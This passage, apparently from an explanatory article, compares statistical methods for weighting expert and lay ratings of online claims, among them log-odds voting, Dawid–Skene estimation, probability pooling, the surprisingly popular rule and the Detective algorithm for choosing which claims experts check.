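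The formula can also guide further recruitment. With unrelated errors, adding a second expert would lower the variance from 0.44 to 0.35, and so would adding an unlimited number of laypeople. With *k* at 0.2, the variance would be 0.45 with the second expert and 0.43 with the extra laypeople. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, explain why enlarging a crowd has limited benefit: sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The twenty laypeople here are equivalent to about 6.4 independent ones, and a crowd of any size would be equivalent to at most nine.

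Experts might not always have the smaller shared bias. If they had all trained at the same place and the laypeople came from many backgrounds, the shared-bias variances could be reversed, at 0.5 for experts and 0.2 for laypeople. An expert panel would then be more accurate than a lay panel of the same size with fewer than ten members, but less accurate with more than ten. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives a similar rule for mixed groups, in which the most accurate type of forecaster should be the majority in a small group and the type whose errors are least related to one another should dominate a large one.

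With the original variances and unrelated errors, the three fact-checkers get a weight of 0.57 on the pay-raise claim. The verdict is then 2.5, close to the 2.6 from equal weights.

### Where the variances come from

A platform can estimate some of these quantities without knowing the truth. Disagreement within each panel shows the random error. Subtracting one panel's rating from the other's cancels the truth, so the variance of the difference is *V*<sub>E</sub> + *V*<sub>C</sub> − 2*k*, the denominator of the weight formula.

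As with the pay-raise claim, the ratings don't show which panel's shared bias causes the gap. In the example with one expert and unrelated errors, the gap has a variance of 1.9, of which shared bias contributes 0.7. The expert should get a weight of 0.47 if all of that 0.7 comes from the laypeople's bias, and 0.11 if it all comes from the experts'.

Using other experts as the benchmark treats the experts' shared bias as truth, so the expert gets a weight of 0.47 instead of the correct 0.37. Here this mistake raises the variance only from 0.44 to 0.46, but the increase would be much larger if the experts had most of the bias.

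### True-or-false votes

Raters who only vote "true" or "false" need a different rule. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study one that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. Each voter gets the weight

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. The side with the larger total wins. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

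No other rule makes fewer mistakes if the voters err independently, true and false claims are equally common, and the platform knows each *p*. This is because each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its side by *p*/(1 − *p*), and logarithms turn this multiplication into addition.

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5 = 0.41. If five laypeople all disagree with the expert, their combined weight is 2.03, so the expert wins, with a 54% chance of being right. Six laypeople have a combined weight of 2.43 and outvote the expert, whose chance of being right falls to 44%. Only the margin of the lay vote matters, so a vote of 13 to 7 against the expert also outweighs the expert.

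The vote is easy to adjust when true and false claims aren't equally common. If four in five claims that reach the raters are false, the platform adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the "false" side. Three laypeople who vote "false" can then outvote an expert who votes "true", but it takes nine laypeople who vote "true" to outvote an expert who votes "false".

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption, and the rule fails badly without it. Suppose that on 30% of claims all the laypeople repeat the same headline, which is right 60% of the time, and that on the rest they judge independently. Each layperson is still right 60% of the time. But in a group of six, all six are correct on 21.3% of claims and all six are wrong on 12.3%, so their unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only 1.7, compared with 11.4 under independence.

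Six unanimous laypeople should therefore get a total weight of 0.55, only slightly more than one independent layperson. An expert who disagrees with them has an 84% chance of being right, yet the standard rule would side with the laypeople. In this model, no number of unanimous laypeople should outvote the expert, because a large crowd is almost never unanimous unless everyone has repeated the same headline. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes the extreme case in which everyone follows one signal, so the majority is exactly as reliable as that signal, however many people vote.

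Knowing how strongly the votes correlate is not enough to correct for this. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews results showing that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. In the headline example, any two laypeople's errors correlate at 0.3, and the majority of a very large crowd is right on 88% of claims. Suppose instead that laypeople judge separately, but 87% of them are right about each claim in an easy half and only 33% about each claim in a deceptive half. The average accuracy is again 60% and the correlation is again about 0.3, but the majority of a very large crowd is right only on the easy half, so its accuracy is 50%, lower than a single layperson's.

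A safer method is to treat the crowd as a single voter and measure how often its majority is right. If the majority is right 80% of the time, the crowd gets a weight of ln 4 = 1.39. One expert with a weight of 2.20 then always overrules the crowd, whose vote matters only when two equally good experts disagree. This method loses information because it treats a 19-to-1 split the same as an 11-to-9 split. With enough expert-checked items, a platform could measure the crowd's accuracy separately for each margin.

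### Mean, median or most common answer

A platform has to summarise each panel's answers before it weighs the panels. The laypeople in the pay-raise example have a mean and a median of 3.5, but 1 and 5 are tied as their most common answers. If the four people who answered 5 decided to defend the claim by answering 7, the mean would rise to 3.9, the median would stay at 3.5, and the most common answer would become 7.

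The median is the standard choice for ordered labels such as PolitiFact's, because the labels may not be equally far apart. Roitero and colleagues acknowledge this, but the mean worked better on the political statements they studied. Using the most common answer tended to overrate false statements, while using the mean did not.

On the 60 COVID-19 claims, their results were a little less one-sided. The mean did best overall, followed by the median, but the median separated grades two steps apart in two of four comparisons and the mean in none.

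One reason to expect the mean to perform better than the median is that it uses the ratings more efficiently. If random errors follow a bell curve, the median of twenty ratings is about as noisy as the mean of thirteen. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but on a seven-point scale one dishonest rater among twenty can move the mean by at most 0.3. A platform that expects organised groups of raters has a better reason to use the median, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

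### Pooling probabilities

Raters can also state how likely a claim is to be false. Suppose an expert says 95% and a crowd says 60%. Linear pooling takes the average, 78%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converts the result back, which gives 84%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this as averaging the raters' evidence. Both methods can use unequal weights. Logarithmic pooling gives confident answers more influence. A rater who says exactly 0% or 100% overrides everyone less certain, so a platform would have to cap extreme answers.

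Both averages are lower than the expert's own 95%, even though the crowd also thinks the claim is probably false. If the crowd's evidence is independent of the expert's, it should make the platform more confident. If the prior odds are also even, the platform should add the crowd's log-odds to the expert's, as in the voting rule, and the result is 97%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the choice with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip come up heads and put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then come up heads twice.

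Extremizing is the name for pushing a pooled probability *p* towards 0 or 1. A common formula is

*p*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>)

With *a* = 1 nothing changes, and larger values push harder. In the coin example, *a* = 1.58 turns 2/3 into 3/4.

The theoretical case for extremizing is strong. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes a related result by Ranjan and Gneiting. Even if each forecaster is well calibrated, so that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, a weighted average of their forecasts is too cautious.

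How far to push the pooled probability towards 0 or 1, known as extremizing, depends on how much evidence the raters share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that less extremizing is appropriate when forecasters share more information, and that the pooled probability should sometimes move towards the middle instead. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm.

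These results mostly concern forecasters who know different things and report them honestly. Raters of online claims may all have read the same misleading page, in which case extremizing would make a wrong verdict more confident. Extremizing is better suited to Resnick's laypeople who searched separately than to those who reviewed the same links. A platform can test whether to extremize by using claims that experts have already checked. If claims with a pooled 80% probability of being false turn out to be false 90% of the time, it should extremize. If they turn out to be false 70% of the time, it should move the probabilities toward 50%.

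### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have repeatedly found that a plain average does at least as well as weights estimated from past performance, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series.

Much of the explanation is that a moderately wrong weight does little harm. In the two-panel model, using *w* instead of the best weight *w*\* adds

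(*w* − *w*\*)² × (*V*<sub>E</sub> + *V*<sub>C</sub> − 2*k*)

to the error variance. With one expert and twenty laypeople, equal weights are off by 0.13, which adds only 0.03. Wang and colleagues also report that methods that ignore correlations between forecasters have done better than methods that try to estimate them. In the example, assuming that *k* is zero when it is really 0.2 adds just 0.002.

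Voting weights can also be imprecise without making the group much less accurate. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider five independent voters, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. The log-odds rule gives the best voter more weight than the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under equal weights. If a judge who is right only 60% of the time sets the weights by how often each voter agrees with the judge, the best voter appears to be right only 58% of the time, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time. This is encouraging for platforms with imperfect benchmarks, although it assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the voters'.

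The other part of the explanation is that estimated weights are noisy. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) restates Smith and Wallis's argument that if the best weight is one half, any error in estimating it makes the combination worse than equal weights. The paper adds that a real advantage over equal weights is hard to detect. In its simulations, where the best weight was 0.25, a test against equal weights detected the difference less than half the time when there were fewer than 1,000 observations. Some of the reported ties between simple and sophisticated methods may therefore hide small improvements.

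Estimating a single weight between two panels is not very hard, though. In the example, a platform could regress claims' true scores on the two panels' ratings, with weights that add up to one. If it knew the true scores of *n* claims, the standard error of the expert weight would be about 0.48/√*n*, so the estimate would beat equal weights on average after around fifteen claims. Weighting each of the twenty laypeople individually is much harder, because the full formula requires twenty variances and 190 covariances.

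This suggests using equal weights within each panel and estimating one weight to combine the two panels. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) notes that equal weights are exactly right when all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. That is a reasonable assumption for raters of one kind when a platform has no record of their past accuracy, but a poor one for a mixture of experts and laypeople.

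Weighting two panels equally can also make the estimate less accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, the equally weighted average beats the better panel alone only when the worse panel's variance is less than three times the better panel's. One expert has a variance of 1.2 and one layperson has 4.5, so averaging the two gives a variance of 1.43, which is worse than asking only the expert.

### Tests on online claims

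Most of the evidence for equal weights comes from economic and other forecasts, whose outcomes eventually become known. For online claims, Roitero and colleagues tested unequal weights within a lay crowd that rated claims about COVID-19. They gave each rater a weight between 0.5 and 1, based on either political views or scores on a cognitive reflection test. Neither method noticeably improved agreement with PolitiFact or made it worse. This was a weak test of weighting, because raters' cognitive reflection scores were unrelated to their accuracy and their political views were only weakly related to it.

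Resnick and colleagues compared panels of laypeople with panels of journalists but did not blend them. We can estimate from their correlations how well a blend would perform. The table shows how well different panels should predict another journalist's ratings, assuming laypeople search for evidence and each panel's scores are first put on a common scale.

| Panel | Correlation with another journalist |
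|---|---|
| One journalist | 0.65 |
| Three journalists | 0.73 |
| Twenty laypeople | 0.75 |
| One journalist and twenty laypeople, equal weights | 0.75 |
| One journalist and twenty laypeople, best weights | 0.76 |
| Three journalists and twenty laypeople, equal or best weights | 0.77 |

The best weight for a single journalist is about a quarter. The improvements look small partly because one journalist's ratings are noisy, so even the average rating from an unlimited number of journalists would reach only √0.65 ≈ 0.81.

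These figures come from a calculation, and a real blend could do somewhat better or worse. The calculation may also give the crowd too little weight, because journalists provide the benchmark.

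## Estimating each rater's reliability

Equal weights make sense when a platform knows nothing about its raters. If the same people rate many claims, the platform can estimate each person's reliability and use the log-odds rule to give more reliable raters more weight. It can estimate reliability by comparing raters' answers with expert verdicts. The pattern of agreement among raters is also evidence of their reliability, even if nobody knows which claims are true.

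Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal judge the same large set of claims. Ann and Bob agree on 74% of them, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Bob and Cal on 56%. If they make their mistakes independently and are as good at judging true claims as false ones, any two raters with reliabilities *r* and *s* satisfy

(2*r* − 1)(2*s* − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

Reliabilities of 90% for Ann, 80% for Bob and 60% for Cal fit all three agreement rates. So do 10%, 20% and 40%, which would mean that all three are usually wrong. These methods must therefore assume that most raters do better than chance.

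### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for larger groups in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They studied errors in patient records, but the same steps work for online claims.

1. Guess the verdicts, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater is wrong.
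3. Recompute the verdicts, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For true-or-false claims, each rater has two reliabilities. Let *t* be the probability that the rater calls a true claim "true", and *f* the probability that the rater calls a false claim "false". Let *q* be the current probability that a given claim is true. Step 2 uses

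*t* = (sum of *q* over the claims the rater called "true") / (sum of *q* over all the claims the rater judged)

and the same formula gives *f*, with 1 − *q* in place of *q* and "false" in place of "true". Step 3 uses

*q* = *T* / (*T* + *F*)

Here *T* is the overall share of true claims, multiplied by *t* for every rater who voted "true" on this claim and by 1 − *t* for every rater who voted "false". *F* is the overall share of false claims, multiplied by 1 − *f* for every "true" vote and by *f* for every "false" vote.

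For example, suppose true and false claims are equally common, two trusting raters each recognise 90% of true claims but only 50% of false ones, and a careful rater recognises 90% of both. If the trusting raters call a claim "true" and the careful one calls it "false", then *T* is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.041 and *F* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.113, so the claim has a 26% chance of being true, despite the two-to-one vote. In the next round it counts as 26% of a true claim and 74% of a false one, which lowers the trusting raters' estimated *f*.

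Later models also account for each item's difficulty. *Whose Vote Should Count More* presents a model that estimates the correct labels, the raters' expertise and the items' difficulty together. The probability that a rater is right is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*ab*</sup>), where *a* is the rater's ability and *b* is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when *b* is 1, but only 55% of the time when *b* is 0.1. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability only slightly. The model was more accurate than majority voting on image labels.

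In this model, though, even a good rater is right only half the time on the hardest possible item. Raters can do worse than that on a persuasive falsehood, since most people may get it wrong.

### When most raters share a false belief

Suppose ten people judge 100 claims. Seven of them believe a rumour that makes 30 false claims look true. Otherwise nobody makes any mistakes.

| Claims | Seven raters answer | Three raters answer | Majority verdict |
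|---|---|---|---|
| 40 true | True | True | True |
| 30 false, unrelated to the rumour | False | False | False |
| 30 false, supported by the rumour | True | False | True |

The Dawid–Skene algorithm starts from the majority's verdicts, so it rates the seven believers as perfect. The other three appear to recognise only 57% of true claims, because they accept just 40 of the 70 that the majority judged true. These three are actually right about every claim, while the believers miss half of the false ones. Further rounds don't change the estimates, because the algorithm never overrules a rater whose estimated error rate is zero.

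A better starting guess doesn't solve the underlying problem. The correct verdicts imply that seven people made the same 30 mistakes, while the majority's verdicts imply that only three did. The algorithm assumes that people make mistakes independently, which makes the second explanation far more likely.

Other methods that score raters by their agreement with one another have the same weakness. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, make a good case that disagreement can indicate an ambiguous item rather than a bad rater, and their scores did better than majority voting on four tasks, such as finding medical relations in sentences and describing sounds. But they also remove raters whose agreement with others is more than a standard deviation from the average. In the rumour example, the believers agree with the other raters 90% of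 the time on average, and the three accurate raters 77%. The average across all raters is 86% and the standard deviation is 6 points, so a simple version of this rule would remove all three accurate raters.

Large numbers of careless or hostile raters cause a similar collapse. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, simulated raters for 3,196 chess positions. As the share of bad raters grew, the accuracy of majority voting, Dawid–Skene and several newer methods dropped suddenly. A platform could therefore get good results for a long time and then fail badly when an organised group arrives.

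### Testing raters on expert-checked claims

*Minimizing Efforts in Validating Crowd Answers* (Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, 2015) adds expert verdicts to the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It fixes *q* at 1 for claims the expert calls true and at 0 for claims the expert calls false, so the crowd cannot outvote the expert on those claims. The fixed verdicts also change the raters' estimated reliabilities, which then change the verdicts on other claims the same people rated.

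In one comparison, this increased accuracy much more than treating the expert as one more rater. An extra vote has little effect if ten people have voted the other way, and the algorithm might even rate the expert as unreliable.

Fixing a few verdicts may still not be enough. In the rumour example, the expert would have to check 19 of the 30 rumour claims before the algorithm reversed its verdicts on the other 11. If the expert picked claims at random, that would take about 63 checks out of 100. So many checks are needed because the algorithm keeps counting the unchecked claims as evidence that the believers are reliable.

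The remedy is to estimate reliability from the checked claims alone. Suppose a rater is right on 16 of 20. The raw rate of 80% is a bit optimistic as an estimate, since people with high scores have usually had some luck. A Beta(2,2) prior corrects for this by adding two imaginary right answers and two imaginary wrong ones, which gives a reliability of

(16 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 0.75

and a log-odds weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Without the prior, the weight would be 1.39. The prior matters more for someone who has rated only two checked claims and got both right. The raw rate would give this person an infinite weight, while the prior gives a reliability of 0.67 and a weight of 0.69.

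Even 20 checked claims leave a lot of uncertainty. The first rater's true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.90.

Estimating separate reliabilities for true and false claims takes more data but can be worthwhile. Suppose ten of the 20 claims were true, and the rater recognised nine of those but only seven of the ten false ones. With the same prior, *t* is 11/14 = 0.79 and *f* is 9/14 = 0.64. A "true" vote from this rater has a weight of ln(0.79/0.36) = 0.79, and a "false" vote has a weight of ln(0.64/0.21) = 1.10. The "false" vote is more informative because this rater tends to believe claims.

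The same method works on the rumour. In a typical random sample of 20 claims, eight are true, six are false and unrelated to the rumour, and six are false and supported by the rumour. With the Beta(2,2) prior, the believers' *f* is 0.50 and the other three raters' is 0.88. With these weights, an unchecked rumour claim has an 86% chance of being false, although seven of the ten raters call it true.

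Scoring raters against a sample of expert-checked claims only works if the sample includes some rumour claims. Otherwise, raters who believe the rumour would get perfect scores. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi suggest grouping similar items and having the expert check an equal number from each group, which would help if the rumour concerned one topic.

Another proposal is to reverse the answers of people who are nearly always wrong on checked items, since such answers are as informative as correct ones. This is reasonable for someone who misread the instructions and swapped the two buttons. It is riskier for partisans, who may be wrong about the checked claims because these happened to favour the other side. Reversing their votes on unrelated topics would add errors.

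Reliability can also change over time and between topics. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, followed 2,413 workers on a commercial labelling platform for about six months. The workers gave six million answers, mostly comparing gestures and faces. A worker's accuracy on one batch of tasks sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. People's knowledge of politics, medicine and finance probably varies at least as much as their ability to compare gestures, so a platform should be careful about using one lifetime score for a rater across all topics.

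Checked claims also bring in the experts' biases, because a rater who correctly rejects a mistaken expert verdict loses weight on every other claim.

### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Experts can also be tested, as in the method Roger Cooke developed around 1990, on questions to which the organisers know, or will soon learn, the answers. The experts give a probability distribution instead of a single answer. As McAndrew and colleagues describe it, a calibration score measures how closely these distributions match what happened. Better-calibrated experts get more weight, and anyone who scores below a chosen threshold gets none.

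For instance, an expert might give a range for each of 20 quantities and be 90% sure that each range contains the true value. About 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident and may be excluded, however distinguished they are.

Weighting raters by calibration alone would reward them for being vague. Someone who gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated on a set where half the claims are true, but tells the platform nothing about which ones. Cooke's method therefore also gives more weight to experts whose distributions are narrow.

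The log-odds rule doesn't use raters' stated confidence. Two fact-checkers who are both right on 16 of 20 claims get the same weight, even if one says "80% sure" each time and the other says "99% sure". Cooke's approach would give more weight to the first, whose confidence matches their accuracy. This is useful if a platform wants to publish probabilities or decide which claims need another review.

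The main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. If other experts supply the answers, fact-checkers score well by thinking like their colleagues, and official records can settle only the more factual questions. The threshold is also a problem for small panels, because if two of a platform's three fact-checkers fail, only one person's judgement counts. Equal weights are hard to beat, so a small fact-checking team may gain little from weighting its members by test performance.

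### Choosing which claims to check

Expert time goes further if each check also improves the verdicts on other claims. Nguyen and colleagues measure how uncertain the algorithm is about a claim by its entropy,

−*q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*)

which is 1 when *q* is 50% and 0 when the verdict is certain. For each unchecked claim, their method reruns the algorithm twice, once as if the expert had said "true" and once as if the expert had said "false". It averages the total entropy left over all claims, using *q* and 1 − *q* as the weights for the two cases, and sends the expert the claim with the largest expected reduction.

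The best claim to check is often not the most uncertain one. Suppose one claim has a *q* of 50% but its raters have judged nothing else, while another has a *q* of 60% and its raters have judged 200 other claims. Checking the first removes 1 unit of entropy. Checking the second removes only 0.97 units from the claim itself, but also shows which of its raters to believe about the other 200.

The method sometimes switches to a second strategy, which picks the claim that should expose the largest number of faulty raters. These include people who answer at random, always give the same answer or are usually wrong. The method sets aside a suspected rater's answers but keeps collecting them, in case later checks show that the person is reliable.

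Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five sets of real crowd labels for image, text-inference and sentiment tasks, using the known answers in place of an expert's. On a set of 108 images, more than 95% of the labels were right after the expert had checked 10% of the images. Always checking the most uncertain image meant checking about 50% to reach the same accuracy. Overall, the method saved up to half of the expert's effort, and in most cases accuracy was close to perfect after the expert had checked 20% of the items.

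Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Learning-from-Crowds through Expert Validation*, reduce the effort further. They also look for items on which two aggregation algorithms disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong. If one algorithm is right on 80% of true-or-false claims and the other on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, the better one is wrong on 37% of the claims where they disagree, compared with 20% overall. Their method passes an expert's label directly to similar items, even if different people rated them.

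This method took 39% to 60% less expert effort than that of Nguyen and colleagues to reach 95% accuracy. The four test sets covered pictures of dogs and monkeys, the ages of faces, and the topics of newsgroup posts, and two of them used simulated crowd labels. Some of the advantage came from a better starting algorithm, but separate tests showed that the new ways of choosing items and spreading labels both helped.

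Spreading labels to similar items could easily mislabel online claims. "Congress raised its members' pay" and "Congress raised its members' office budgets" share most of their words, but the first is false of the 2022 spending bill and the second is true. A platform would need to match claims very precisely by meaning.

Choosing claims by uncertainty also fails when most raters share a false belief. In the rumour example, the algorithm assigns probability 1 to its wrong verdicts, so their entropy is zero and the expert would never see them. The expert should therefore also check some randomly chosen claims. These checks will often confirm the crowd's verdict, but they may reveal a shared mistake.

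Nguyen and colleagues' safeguard against expert mistakes has a similar problem. It re-estimates the label of each checked item without the expert's label, and sends the item back for the expert to reconsider if the two disagree. When the team replaced 15% of the expert labels with wrong ones, the safeguard caught them all. With the rumour, however, it would flag the expert's correct verdicts. An expert with good evidence can confirm them, but one who is tired or unsure might give in to the crowd. In a small trial with five experts, who could see the crowd's answer, 8% of the expert labels on one set were wrong, and in each case the crowd had made the same mistake.

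Expert checks are also worse value for fact-checking than for labelling images. Nguyen and colleagues found that they were better value than more crowd answers unless an expert answer cost over 100 times as much as a crowd answer. Their most realistic scenario assumed that it cost 12.5 times as much. Allen's team paid about $0.09 per lay rating, so a 30-minute fact-check at $25 an hour would cost nearly 140 times as much. At that ratio, more lay ratings may be better value, as long as the crowd's errors are mostly random.

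*User Guidance for Efficient Fact Checking* (Nguyen, Weidlich and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test on online claims. One of its three datasets contained 4,856 claims from Snopes, which appeared in 80,421 documents from 23,260 sources. Guided checking reached a precision of over 90% with half the effort of simpler methods. But the model estimated the trustworthiness of websites and documents, not of human raters. The study shows that one fact-check can improve the verdicts on related claims, but not that this would work equally well with a crowd's ratings.

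All these methods are designed to get as many verdicts right as possible with a given amount of expert time. A platform may care more about reducing the number of people who see false claims, which the algorithm in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) is designed to do.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Researchers at MIT and Princeton devised a rule that can sometimes find the right answer without any help from experts, even when only a minority of raters know it. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. If 60% of raters call a claim true but they expected 75% to do so, the rule picks "false", because 40% chose it and only 25% were expected to.

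Informed people often know what the uninformed believe. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who know that it is Harrisburg can guess that many others will say yes, while those who think it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share.

McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, explain the logic with two possible worlds. This can be applied to a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. In one world, the claim is true and 80% of people see a piece of evidence that supports it. In the other, the claim is false but 70% still see that evidence, perhaps because it is a widely shared but weak article.

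Someone who sees the evidence should give the claim a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7) = 53% and vote "true". Someone who doesn't should give it 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40% and vote "false". A large majority will vote "true" whether the claim is true or false, so majority voting can't distinguish the two cases. Everyone knows that the "true" vote will be either 80% or 70%, and their predictions average about 75%, so "true" is surprisingly popular if the actual vote is 80%, and "false" is surprisingly popular if it is 70%.

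McCoy and Prelec cite an earlier proof that the rule finds the right answer if there are infinitely many raters, they reason perfectly, and enough evidence exists. The raters must also share an understanding of how common each kind of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Real crowds don't meet these conditions, so in practice the rule depends on whether informed raters predict uninformed raters' answers better than uninformed raters predict theirs.

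That seems doubtful for some online claims. Believers in a conspiracy theory often know that most people reject it, while everyone else may underestimate how many believers there are. If 10% of raters call the theory true and raters predict on average that 6% will, the rule will endorse the theory. The rule cannot tell whether a minority has better information or only thinks it does.

The rule may also be easy to manipulate. Suppose 9 of 90 honest raters call a false claim true, and all 90 predict that 12% will. The rule correctly picks "false". If ten organised raters then join, vote "true" and predict that nobody else will, the vote for "true" rises to 19% and the average prediction falls to 10.8%, so the rule picks "true". Using the median prediction would keep the prediction at 12%, but the 19% vote would still exceed it.

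McCoy and Prelec turned the rule into a statistical model that gives each answer a probability and, when people answer several questions, estimates each person's expertise. It performed well compared with other models on data from seven studies, on topics that included art prices and skin lesions. These results show that the idea works in practice, but not that it would work on news claims. Resnick's team already asked their lay raters to predict other people's opinions, so testing the model on news claims might not need a new experiment.

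### Gains over a plain average

Estimated reliabilities help most when items have few ratings or many raters are poor. Otherwise the gains can disappear. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared methods on ten real labelling datasets and found that most did worse than majority voting when each item had at least five labels and most raters were good. Methods such as Dawid–Skene, which estimate a full set of error rates for each rater, had lower average accuracy than majority voting.

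Only Li and colleagues' own method did significantly better than majority voting. It estimates just one weight per rater, roughly the inverse of their error rate, with a fixed minimum so that even someone who seems to get everything wrong keeps a small vote. This is a compromise between equal and estimated weights, and its success fits the general finding that noisy weights can do more harm than good.

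The evidence on credibility ratings is thinner and mixed. The best of Godel's trained algorithms beat the simple rules, but most did not. Weighting raters by accuracy helped Soprano's crowd catch more deepfakes but also raised more false alarms. The weights Roitero's team tried did not measure reliability directly.

Reliability weights had little chance of helping in these experiments, because each person judged so few items. Even Allen's raters judged only 20 articles each. If a platform used ten of those articles to test the raters, the score of someone who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the platform could easily mistake a good rater for a mediocre one. Volunteers who rate hundreds of posts would give it much more data for estimating reliability.

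## Using crowd ratings to choose what experts check

A platform can also give the crowd and the experts different jobs instead of averaging their ratings. Users flag posts that look false, a rule ranks the posts, and fact-checkers give the final verdict on the few they have time for. A mistaken flag then usually wastes a check instead of producing a wrong verdict, so the crowd can be useful without being very accurate.

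Suppose 10% of items are false, and a user flags 40% of the false items they see and 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 items, the user would flag 40 of the 100 false ones and 45 of the 900 true ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that an item is false from 10% to 40/85, or 47%. A second, independent flag from a similar user raises it to 88%. Fact-checkers who checked ten random items would find one falsehood on average, but if they checked ten items with two such flags, they would find almost nine. Flagged items are less likely to be false when falsehoods are rarer. If only 1% of items were false, two flags would raise the probability to 39%.

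### Ranking items by the views a check would prevent

If a platform wants to reduce the number of people who see falsehoods, it should rank items for checking by the probability that each is false multiplied by the number of views it is still likely to get. An item that is less likely to be false can then rank above a more doubtful one if many more people are going to see it.

| Item | Probability of being false | Views to come | Expected views of a falsehood prevented |
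|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 47% | 10,000 | 4,700 |
| No flags, very popular | 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Two flags | 88% | 3,000 | 2,600 |

These figures hold only if checks are instant and a "false" verdict stops all further views. If a check takes a day, and the first item would get 8,000 of its 10,000 views in that time, checking it prevents only about 940 views. It would then rank last, unless the other two items were spreading just as fast.

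### The Detective algorithm

Sebastian Tschiatschek and colleagues use this ranking in Detective, the algorithm they present in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*. Detective repeats four steps every day.

1. Estimate the probability that each unchecked item is false, from who has flagged it and who has seen it without flagging it.
2. Multiply this by the number of people who have yet to see the item, which a model of how news spreads has to predict.
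3. Send the top few items to an expert, and block those that the expert calls false.
4. Use the expert's verdicts to update the record of everyone who saw the checked items.

Detective measures each user's reliability with two probabilities, that of flagging a false item and that of leaving a true one unflagged. Both depend on effort as well as judgement. A user who looks carefully at only half of the items, and recognises 80% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones among them, will flag 40% of all false items and 5% of all true ones, like the users in the example.

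Step 1 uses Bayes' rule. Each flag from such a user multiplies the odds that the item is false by 0.40/0.05 = 8. Each such user who sees the item but doesn't flag it multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. The probability of 88% is therefore right only if no other such users have seen the item. If ten have seen it and two of them have flagged it, the probability is 15%.

The reliabilities come only from expert-checked items, so agreeing with other users doesn't improve anyone's record.

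Ranking by the best current estimates would leave some good users undiscovered. Suppose a newcomer is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. On average their flags are uninformative, so they don't move any item up the ranking. If the expert never checks an item the newcomer has seen, their record stays empty. Detective avoids this by drawing each user's reliabilities at random from the values that fit their record, then ranking the items as if the draws were correct. About half the time, it assumes the newcomer is always right, and the items they flagged move up the ranking. Checking one of those items then shows which kind of user they are. Users with long records get almost the same draw every day, so the randomness mainly affects people with short ones.

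Tschiatschek's team studied a simplified setting where each item spreads for only one day. They proved that an algorithm using only its single best estimate of each user's reliability can fall short by a fixed amount every day, compared with one that knows everyone's true reliability, while Detective's average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero. The proof gives little idea of how long this takes, because the bound can grow exponentially with the number of users.

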